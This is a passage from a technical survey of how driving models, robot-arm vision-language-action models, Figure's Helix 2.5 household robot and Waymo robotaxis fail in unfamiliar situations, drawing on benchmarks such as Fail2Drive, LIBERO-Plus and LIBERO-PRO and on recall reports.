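| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 |

BevAD, TFv6 and BridgeDrive, none of which is built on a language model, clearly outperform the SimLingo-based models on the changed routes. Even BridgeDrive's success rate is 20 percentage points lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones.

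The largest gains come from adding separate checks to an unchanged driving model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks each planned path against an independent account of the scene. If it rejects every path, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as going round an obstacle or reversing, and the system checks that too. Adding only a rule that brakes when the car gets too close to something reduced SparseDriveV2's success rate from 52.5% to 45.0% on a subset of the changed routes. A car that stops for an obstacle may also need a way to get moving again. The system's gains come partly from detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles that its developers added for the Fail2Drive tests.

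Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, report the highest scores on Fail2Drive, but they also used the benchmark to improve their system. The system combines driving models with hand-built skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane, and with a vision-language model that proposes which skill to use. With BridgeDrive, the final version succeeded on 96.5% of routes, averaged over the familiar and changed sets. By then the developers had revised the skills after failures on the benchmark, so many of the situations were no longer new to the system. In a fairer test before those revisions, the system raised SimLingo's average success rate from 67.2% to 80.0%. Part of that gain may come from LiDAR, which SimLingo does not have on its own.

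None of these scores predicts how often a car would crash on a real road. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that CARLA is only partly realistic and no finite test can cover every rare situation. They limit their claims to comparisons within the simulator, but argue that a model must be robust in CARLA before it can be robust in reality. This is reasonable for a model trained in CARLA, but less convincing for one trained on real footage, which might fail in the simulator because of the artificial graphics and still brake correctly on a street. Real robotaxis have also had trouble with closed lanes, however, so the problem of blocked roads is not limited to simulation.

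## Robot arms that repeat a familiar motion when the scene is rearranged

In unfamiliar situations, the driving models tended to continue along the lane. Robot arms similarly tend to repeat familiar motions, which is easier to study because their tasks are short and a simulator can rearrange a tabletop thousands of times. Many researchers use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet or groceries in a basket. They fine-tune a vision-language-action model on about 50 demonstrations of each task, all in nearly the same layout, and then test it in that layout. Recent models succeed in well over 90% of these tests.

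### Seven changes to a familiar task

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks after changing one thing at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
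| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout (extra objects or a moved target) | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Both models coped fairly well with new lighting and backgrounds. They did much worse when the camera or the arm started in a different position, though some of these changes were large. For example, the camera could be up to twice as far away as in training.

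A second camera on the arm's wrist helped a lot. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded only 16.8% of the time after the viewpoint changed. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero, so these models do depend on their images, unlike some vision-language models, which answered driving questions just as well from black pictures.

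Newer models are much more robust. Over all seven kinds of change, Fei and colleagues measured success rates of 53.6% for π0 and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% for its own model. But some new models still do worse when the camera or starting pose changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded on 80.0% of all 10,030 test variants, but on only 65.7% of those with a new camera viewpoint and 60.8% of those with a new starting pose.

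More varied training data largely fixes the failures caused by camera changes. For the model in *ZimaBlue* (2026), training on LIBERO-Plus's own varied demonstrations raised success after camera changes from 58.1% to 95.4%. Fei and colleagues found a similar rise for a version of OpenVLA-OFT, from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

### Deleting the instruction

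Fei and colleagues were surprised that rewording the instruction did so little harm, so they ran two more tests to see whether the models used it at all. In one, they deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on the Object tasks, in which the arm has to put a particular grocery item into a basket, but it fell considerably on tasks with several stages. In the other, they named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. The researchers concluded that models tend to ignore language completely.

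In three of LIBERO's four task suites, a model can usually identify the task from the scene alone, so it has little need for the instruction. The exception is the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene.

### Changes that call for a different action

In most of the LIBERO-Plus tests, the objects stay where they were in training, so the gripper still has to go to the same places. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* calls changes like these nuisance changes. Swapping two cans is a counterfactual change, because the arm has to reach somewhere else for the can named in the instruction.

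An aid that helps with nuisance changes, such as a different camera position, may not help with changes in layout. The model in *StellaVLA* (2026) receives a structured description of a demonstration along with its instruction. It scored 23.5 points higher than a baseline on camera changes but only 0.1 points higher on layout changes, where the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

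The benchmark *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) contains both kinds of change. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* used it to test π0.5, the successor to π0, and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. The table shows each model's average success rate over the benchmark's four suites, in per cent.

| Test | Kind of change | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original task | None | 96 | 93 |
| Reworded instruction | Nuisance | 96 | 92 |
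| New object appearance | Nuisance | 87 | 77 |
| Swapped positions | Counterfactual | 27 | 1 |
| Different task | Counterfactual | 26 | 20 |

An average over all the tests hides this split. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that the older model OpenVLA scores 52% overall on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard without solving any test with swapped positions or a different task.

The leaderboard's figures for tests that change the task are also misleading because of a fault in the benchmark's software. The software read the instruction from the name of the task file, so the robot received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new task, and a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. π0.5 averages about 1% on these tests on the leaderboard, compared with 26% when it receives the right instruction. The tasks are feasible, since a scripted program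 given the location of every object completed 90 of 100 on the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time.

### What the arm does instead

A low success rate does not reveal what the arm did wrong. The researchers behind *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* ran 381 probes of π0.5 in which they changed the instruction, the scene or both, and labelled the arm's behaviour in each:

| Behaviour | Runs | Share |
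| --- | --- | --- |
| Performed the original task | 200 | 52% |
| Performed another task from training | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Did what the change required, or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| Made no coherent motion | 16 | 4% |

Overall, 69% of the runs followed a familiar behaviour. A second person independently labelled 117 of the runs and agreed 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar. The share depends on the mix of probes, and rises to 87% of 291 runs when two kinds of probe in which the familiar behaviour could still be correct are left out. GR00T-N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of the same 381 probes and collapsed more often, in 13%.

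In these failures, the arm can move smoothly while doing the wrong task. When told to put a plate, not a bowl, on the cabinet, π0.5 could still pick up the bowl cleanly and put it there. Someone watching only for jerky or hesitant movement would miss the error.

The wrong tasks also show that the instruction affects which learned motion π0.5 repeats, even when that motion doesn't match the instruction. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction in the Goal suite, the arm performed some other task from its training in 21 of 30 runs. If π0.5 ignored language, it would usually have done the original task, because the scene was the same.

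π0.5 also used its cameras while it carried out the wrong task. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, it reached the new position in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object, it usually went to the target's old place and picked up whatever stood there. They then combined the two changes by swapping the objects and shifting the one in the old place by 10 cm. In all nine runs, the arm followed this wrong object to its shifted position. It was therefore not replaying fixed coordinates. The instruction selected a familiar motion, and vision adjusted the details.

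Tests of the model's internals support this account. The researchers took 45 runs in which π0.5 had performed another training task and compared its internal state with the states that the ten training instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 of the runs, the closest match was the state for the task the arm actually performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs.

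During runs on the Object suite, they also replaced the internal state with one computed for a different task. The gripper ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The arm never completed the other task, possibly because the replacement state came from a single opening image and did not change as the arm moved.

These results contradict the claim that models ignore language, but only for π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction for a different model, OpenVLA-OFT, which may well depend on it less than those two do. A model can also use the instruction in the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, but hardly need it in the Object suite.

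### Why more of the same demonstrations does not help

π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 both learn to imitate by a method called flow matching. A training step takes a demonstrated motion a and some random noise a₀, and blends them into

$$b = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a$$

where t lies between 0 and 1. The model receives the blend b together with t, the camera images s and the instruction ℓ, and learns to predict d = a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated motion. In use, it starts from noise and follows its own predictions to a complete motion.

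The loss is the squared error of the prediction. The best possible prediction, d*, is therefore the average of d over all the demonstrations consistent with the model's input:

$$d^* = \mathbb{E}[\,d \mid b,\,t,\,s,\,\ell\,] \approx \mathbb{E}[\,d \mid b,\,t,\,k(\ell)\,]$$

Here k(ℓ) is the training instruction that ℓ most resembles. The approximation on the right holds when each instruction comes with nearly the same motion in every demonstration. The images then add almost nothing to the prediction, so a model can reach a low loss by looking up a motion for each instruction.

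Suppose that in every demonstration of "put the can in the box", the can stands 20 cm to the left of the gripper. One model might learn to reach for the can wherever it is, and another to reach 20 cm to the left whenever it receives this instruction. Both fit the demonstrations perfectly, and more demonstrations with the can in the same place would not favour either. Adding demonstrations with the can on the right would favour the first model, because the second could not predict which way to reach. This is another case of underspecification, like the two street maps that fitted the same taxi routes.

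The equation shows only that training allows a lookup. The evidence that training produces one comes from the arm's behaviour. The real models are less crude than the second model in the example, since π0.5 could correct for a 10 cm shift.

The researchers trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations, and the results support the argument. From the smallest amount to the largest, success with swapped positions barely changed on three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on the Object suite. In every suite, success with swapped positions and with different tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks. The researchers trained only one model on each amount, and a fourfold range can't rule out an effect from far larger datasets.

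Reinforcement learning did not close the gap either. The researchers had the model practice the original tasks by trial and error and rewarded it for success, but its scores on the counterfactual tests changed by less than four points. This result would make sense if the practice scenes, like the demonstrations, never required a different motion for the same instruction.

### Training on pairs of scenes

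The remedy in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* is to add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different motion. The researchers call it equivariant counterfactual training. In simulation it has four steps:

1. Take an existing demonstration and mirror or shift the objects, leaving the instruction unchanged.
2. Transform the gripper's path in the same way and replay it in the new scene.
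3. Keep the new demonstration only if the task succeeds.
4. Train on the original and its counterpart in the same update, adding their losses.

Averaged over the four suites, this raised π0.5's success with swapped positions from 36% to 59%. The starting figure differs from the 27% in the earlier table because both models in this comparison kept the language part of the network frozen. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, since training on the same data without pairing gave 56%. None of the swapped test layouts closely matched a new training layout. Success on the original tasks stayed at about 96%, still far above the 59% with swapped positions.

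Retraining helped only with distinctions that the new data contained. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial suite, the ordinary π0.5 still put the bowl in the original place in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 for the retrained model. When the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. Every training instruction in that suite mentions the same black bowl, so a model could ignore the object's name and still fit the data.

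The researchers then tested the idea on a real arm, which had to put one of four objects into a cardboard box. Each model learned from 400 demonstrations. The standard model had all 400 in one layout, while the others had 100 in each of four mirrored layouts. The table shows how many trials succeeded.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
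| Reworded instruction | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| New object in a new position | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

For the last test, the researchers retrained the four-layout models without the layout that matched the swapped one. The gain from 3 to 35 successes at new positions is far too large to be chance, but the gain from 30 to 35 could be. The four layouts also covered more of the table, so some of the new positions may have been closer to ones the arm had practised. Either way, a developer with a fixed number of demonstrations would do better to rearrange the objects between demonstrations than to repeat one layout.

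Existing datasets may contain useful pairs. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, includes the same instructions in scenes whose drawers and switches are in different places. Pairing these demonstrations raised π0.5's rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76% without any new data, though the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

### A mirrored scene that made things worse

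In the first attempt on the Object suite, the researchers mirrored each scene from front to back, which changed where the arm had to go but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The model had been trained on contradictory examples that paired the same instruction and very similar images with two different motions.

Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects after the front-to-back mirroring, moved the landmarks enough for the model to distinguish the scenes, and success on the original tasks recovered to between 93% and 97%. The new data therefore have to include more than one motion and show the model which one is right. Even with such data, success with swapped positions stayed below 8% in these small trials on a single suite. It rose substantially only when the researchers trained on all four suites together.

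Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 simulated demonstrations, most with objects and furniture in random places, and gave their model an explicit list of the objects and their positions. Its success rate averaged 55% on LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped positions and different tasks. To check that the model used the list, they shuffled the positions in it but left the camera images correct, and success on the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

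The list came from a small network on top of a frozen DINOv3 encoder. The network found more than 99% of the objects, with a typical error of under 3 mm, so the self-supervised features contained the positions a model needs to cope with a rearranged table, at least in simulated scenes with known objects. π0.5's own encoder may not supply these positions as well, but the result suggests that the failure can come from how a model learns to act rather than from what its encoder records.

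Motions can also become tied to particular objects. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards. π0.5 did both almost perfectly but could not rotate the banana. Their own model, which keeps its image and language encoders frozen and handles the object's location separately from the skill, reliably applied skills learned on one object to another.

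### Robots in cluttered rooms

The LIBERO models learned each task from a few demonstrations, which makes memorised motions more likely. A general-purpose model that needs no task-specific training might avoid this problem. In an early test, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025, *Beyond performance*) ran one such model, Octo, which was trained on real robot recordings, in an industrial simulation. Its performance fell sharply although the tasks and images differed little from its training, and the researchers found weaknesses in how it linked words to images. The move to simulated images may explain some of the drop.

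*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of five newer models, which received no further training. The test had eight tasks set in simulated homes, with 1,009 indoor scenes. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. The table shows the results of the three strongest models on five of the tasks, in per cent.

| Task | π0.5 | DreamZero | MolmoAct2 |
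| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up an object surrounded by others | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Pick up an object covered by others | 11.3 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Take an object out of a closed container, such as a drawer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grasp an object by the right part | 19.4 | 26.6 | 23.6 |
| Stack blocks of different sizes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Guru and colleagues kept only scenes that a planning program with full information could complete. Their simulator seems to be a reasonable guide to reality, since the five models ranked in the same order in 295 real trials with cluttered scenes as they did in simulation.

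Every model's success rate fell by more than half when at least five other objects stood near the target, mainly because the arm went for the wrong object. More detailed instructions hardly helped. For example, asking for a pan "by the handle" made little difference to where the arm grasped it. Success rates roughly doubled when a grasp on any part of the object counted, so the models could often lift the object but did not reliably choose how to hold it.

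The models tended to succeed in the same scenes, even though they differ in design. DreamZero, for instance, also learns to predict how the scene will change. In 38 of 1,000 scenes with surrounding clutter, π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 all succeeded, compared with about 5.5 expected if their successes had been independent.

Guru and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because the developers of all five models fine-tuned them on the same collection of robot recordings, DROID. In a sample of 396 DROID recordings, only about 17% had four or more objects close to the target, and the instructions almost never mentioned a hidden object or a particular part to grasp.

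This explanation is plausible but untested. The models may also succeed in the same scenes because those scenes are easier, whatever the models were trained on. Guru and colleagues also tested TiPToP, which combines a vision-language model with a conventional motion planner. It did nearly twice as well as the best general-purpose model, but it too got much worse as clutter increased. To settle the matter, researchers would have to fine-tune one of these models on more cluttered recordings and retest it.

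### New tasks and several changes at once

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models fine-tuned on LIBERO in 270 new scenes. The models succeeded 32.9% of the time on average when the kinds of task, layout and instruction all matched LIBERO's training data, and 7.2% of the time when at least one went beyond it. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO itself, succeeded only 8.0% of the time across all the new scenes.

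π0.5 did far better than the rest, with 64.1% on the familiar kinds of scene and 45.5% on the others. That is a relative drop of 29%, compared with 78% for the average model. Its developers have also tried it in real homes. The comparison does not reveal which part of its design or training made the difference, since the models differ in many ways.

Xiao and colleagues also combined changes, such as a new object size, a shifted image and small errors in the arm's movements. They scored how much of its normal performance a model kept, with 100 meaning no loss. The average score was 16.5 for the combination whose changes all came from one category and 2.9 for the one whose changes came from three.

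A combination can do more harm than its parts would suggest. If two changes acted independently, each would reduce success by the same factor whether or not the other was present. Success under both would then be

$$s_{12} = \frac{s_1\,s_2}{s_0}$$

where s₀ is success without any change, and s₁ and s₂ are success under each change alone. A model that drops from 90% to 72% under one change and to 60% under the other should reach 48% under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success than this rule predicts. Testing changes one at a time, as most benchmarks do, can therefore make a robot look safer than it is in a room where the light, the camera and the objects have all changed.

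Training aimed at known weaknesses helped here too. Xiao and colleagues picked scenes in which all 12 models had failed every time, fine-tuned π0.5 on successful demonstrations from some of those scenes, and tested it on the rest. Its success rate rose by 72.4 percentage points. In a test of combined changes, its score rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points after training on LIBERO-Plus data, which vary one thing at a time. However, the first test used only six scenes, which exposed the same weaknesses the training targeted.

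## Household robots in homes they have never entered

A robot arm that trains on 50 nearly identical demonstrations can score well by memorising motions. A household robot can't rely on this, because every home has different furniture in different places and a developer can't record demonstrations in all of them. Brett Adcock (2026), founder of the humanoid robot maker Figure, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was having its robot do chores there "without any new training".

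*Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization* reports that Helix 2.5, the model that controlled Figure's robot, completed its chore in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A second model, with the same design and training on the chores but no pretraining on recordings of people, succeeded in 35. Figure changed only the pretraining, so this comparison isolates its effect, which the Fail2Drive results could not do because the driving models differed in many other ways.

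### New homes, familiar chores

"Zero-shot" refers here to both the homes and the objects, as Park Junghwan (2026) explains in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of the report. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding used in the test were not in the data used to train the robot on its chores; an AI model checked for overlap and people reviewed the result. The robot worked with whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home had.

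Figure fine-tuned the pretrained model separately for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, using demonstrations from other places. It then used one fixed version per chore in all 30 homes. The results therefore apply to three specialised models built from the same pretrained model, and do not show how the robot would handle a chore it had not been trained on.

Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels without controlling how they creased, and messed up the beds. These are counterfactual changes as well as nuisance ones, because the robot had to move differently each time and a memorised path would rarely have worked.

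The table shows how many of the 140 trials of each chore succeeded.

| Chore | Condition for success | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Folding | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Bed-making | Pillows and blanket corners at the head of the bed, blanket flat | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
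| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without pretraining, but Park notes that the counts come to 8.3%. 爱范儿 (ifanr) reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) that the evaluation was blind, which normally means the testers did not know which model they were scoring.

Partly finished chores received no credit, so a folded towel that missed the basket was a failure. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the blanket. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

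A long chore gives a robot many chances to fail. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance q of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate would require

$$q = 0.40^{1/14} \approx 0.94$$

The same calculation gives about 89% per towel. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent. In *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), GeekPark (极客公园) compares Figure's results with those of its competitor Sunday Robotics, which reports that its model ACT-2 succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved a single garment, so 89% is a fairer comparison than 62%, though the tests still differed in what the robots folded and where.

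### How precise the 56% is

If the 420 trials were independent, the usual 95% interval for the success rate would be

$$0.564 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{420}} = 0.564 \pm 0.047$$

or roughly 52% to 61%. But the trials took place in only 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. Trials in the same home share its floor, its lighting and the space around its bed. If the robot can't get round one side of a bed, it will probably fail there again and again, and the tenth failure adds little information about other homes.

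Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, which multiplies the variance of the estimate:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same home. With m = 14 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.3 times as large and the interval widens to about 49% to 64%. If every trial in a home ended the same way, ρ would be 1, leaving only 30 independent results and an interval of 39% to 74%. The real correlation must be well below 1, because GeekPark reports that the robot had successes in all 30 homes, and an overall rate of 56% means it also failed in many of them.

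Pretraining still helps even in the extreme case. The two models differ by 48 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 20 points.

Neither interval applies to homes unlike the ones in the trial. All 30 were rentals in one region, and GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked like well-lit show homes in the video.

### What the robot learned from people

The pretraining data, called Index, consist of videos that people record with an app while they cook, clean, fold laundry or work in places such as restaurants and warehouses. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people have uploaded more than 16 million videos and downloaded the app in 108 countries. Every 1,000 hours of recordings contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Figure filters the videos, removes near-duplicates, rebalances the mix of tasks and adds text captions.

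Figure did not say in that announcement what the model predicts from the videos. If it predicts a person's next movement, the training is self-supervised in the broad sense, because the recordings already contain the correct answer. It is also close to imitation learning, since Figure pays people to perform the tasks. This is very different from training an encoder on photographs found on the web.

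Pretraining also included the three chores. According to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Tech) in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, none made up more than 1.90% of Index. The app receives 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At 1.90%, one day's uploads would contain about 820 hours of a single chore before filtering. Index may also include some of the same mass-produced toys and towels, because Figure's reported check for overlap covered the chore-specific data.

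The model without pretraining is a weak baseline. It started from random weights and learned only from the chore demonstrations, whereas most robot models, including Figure's previous model, Helix 02, start from a pretrained vision-language model. The 48-point gain therefore compares Index with no pretraining. Testing whether videos of people are better than the usual starting point would require a third model, pretrained on web data and fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

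Figure also argues that more data will bring further gains. It pretrained four models on nested portions of Index, the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest, and kept the model size and later training the same. Tencent Tech reports that each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action. The results of the three smaller runs predicted that of the largest to within 0.54% of the total improvement. The trend is regular, but lower next-action error may not mean that the robot completes more tasks. The taxi models predicted next turns almost perfectly and still failed after a detour. The published trend does not give a success rate for each amount of data, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how much more video would raise the success rate from 56% to 90%.

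### How many homes a robot needs to train in

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, tested more directly how the variety of training homes affects a robot. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that later repeated familiar motions on LIBERO's rearranged tables. The researchers trained the household version on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in about 100 homes, combined with a much larger mixture of other data, including data from other robots, laboratory tasks and web images with text. This mixture supplied 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training. In use, the model first writes the next step, such as "pick up the plate", then produces the movements for it.

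The model was tested in three real homes that were not in its training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and laundry in a basket. Putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. Figure gave no partial credit, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

To measure the effect of variety, the team trained versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct training samples. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model performed about as well as a control model that had trained in the test homes.

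For these chores, then, the generalisation gap had nearly closed, but the wheeled-robot data alone was not enough. A model trained on the 104 locations without the other data did significantly worse, as did one trained in the test homes without the other data. The broad mixture therefore helped even in familiar homes.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports the effect of removing each source of training data. The robot had to put away objects that the tester named. The table shows its success rate (%) for kinds of object that were in its robot training data and kinds that were not.

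| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without web images and text | 82 | 74 |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67 | 49 |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57 | 31 |

The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, presumably because those particular objects were easier to handle. It is therefore better to compare versions of the model within each column than to compare one column with another. Web data made almost no difference for familiar kinds of object but added 20 points for unfamiliar ones. Recordings of other robots helped more than web data did with both kinds.

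These gains come from varied data and should not all be credited to learning without labels. People marked the steps of the robots' chores by hand, and some of the web data consisted of questions with answers or pictures with boxes drawn round the objects. Most of the robot recordings are also demonstrations that people had to perform.

Robots may also need varied pretraining to learn from people. In another experiment, Physical Intelligence pretrained models on robot data and added human recordings only during fine-tuning. A model's features for human and robot examples were very different after little or no pretraining, but much more closely aligned after larger and more varied pretraining. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the features, which can distort distances, but it is consistent with Figure's bet that robots can learn from human movements. With its newer model, π0.7, Physical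 Intelligence also aims to transfer skills between different types of robot in unseen places.

Both companies tested their own robots. π0.5 did worse in Guru and colleagues' simulated homes, where it struggled with clutter and closed containers. That version controlled a stationary arm and was fine-tuned on different data, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that an unfamiliar home is easier for a robot when its worktops are clear.

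### Whether the remaining failures come from novelty

Two competitors publicly criticised Helix 2.5, according to GeekPark. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and that a robot that fails nearly half the time isn't reliable. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots at another company, went further and called the results evidence that imitation learning can't generalise. By Ensslen's definition, a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time.

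That definition mixes two problems, because success in unfamiliar homes alone cannot show whether Helix 2.5 fails because the home is new or because the chore is hard. If it succeeded 95% of the time in homes where it had trained, new homes would be causing most of its failures. If it succeeded only 60% of the time in the homes where it had trained, the chores would be hard for it anywhere.

One comparison favours the second explanation. Helix 02 had learned the same chores from data collected at the place where Figure tested it. Tencent Tech reports that Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate across the 30 new homes with half as much chore-specific data. The comparison is rough, because Helix 02 was a different model tested at a single site, but it agrees with the π0.5 result. Zhao's objection is stronger, because a robot can perform almost as well in a new home as in a familiar one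 and still be too unreliable to do the laundry unsupervised.

Some of the remaining errors involve novelty, such as the persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles that Black and colleagues report. Others would occur in any home. π0.5's arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Helix 2.5 could recover from some mistakes by stepping back, changing its stance or walking round to the other side of the bed.

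### Unfinished chores and injuries

The percentage of chores a robot finishes is a poor measure of its safety, especially in homes with children or pets. Leaving a towel on the floor counts as a failure but harms nobody. A robot could also knock over a vase on its way to the last toy and still pass the trial.

Figure counts safety interventions as failures, which avoids inflating the success rate but hides what went wrong. The 183 failures combine chores that ran out of time, towels that missed the basket and any times a person had to stop the robot. A robot stopped twice and one stopped 100 times could both score 56%. To judge the danger, a buyer would need to know how many interventions there were, the reason for each, and whether the robot damaged anything or came into contact with anyone.

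π0.5 sends target positions straight to simple motor controllers, and Black and colleagues state that it uses no additional path planning or collision detection. If the model fails to respond to a hand in the way, no separate collision check will stop the arm.

According to the Wikipedia article *Figure AI*, the company's former head of product safety sued it in November 2025, claiming to have been fired for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The allegation concerns the robots' strength, not an actual injury.

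The 420 Helix 2.5 trials lasted at most about 72 hours in total, given their time limits. Even if nobody was hurt, 72 hours is far too short to reveal an injury that happens once in several thousand hours of housework.

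## Robotaxis at closed lanes, police signals and school buses

Some robotaxis, unlike Figure's household robots, have operated long enough to leave a public record of rare events. Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis had driven more than 170 million miles by June 2026, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. They have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and both problems continued after Waymo changed its software to prevent them.

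The most detailed accounts are in recall reports, which carmakers must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, when they find a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means it sends them new software or limits where they drive. Waymo writes its own recall reports, so any explanation in them is the company's.

### The foundation model and what surrounds it

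According to Waymo's website in December 2025, the foundation model in its driving system has two parts that interpret the scene. An encoder combines camera, LiDAR and radar data to support fast reactions. A vision-language model, built on Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, handles unusual scenes that need more interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car. The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

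This design has more safeguards than most of the research models in the earlier tests. The system checks a proposed path before the car follows it. The cars also use detailed maps, and the sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, four LiDAR sensors and six radars. When a car can't resolve a situation, it can contact a remote assistant, who answers questions or suggests a route but does not steer.

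Remote help is too slow for an emergency that lasts a second or two. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. An assistant has more time when a car enters a closed freeway lane, because the car may drive for a while before it reaches a worker or machine.

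### A school bus fix that may not have worked

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a bad interaction between a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and the software's method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August 2025. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

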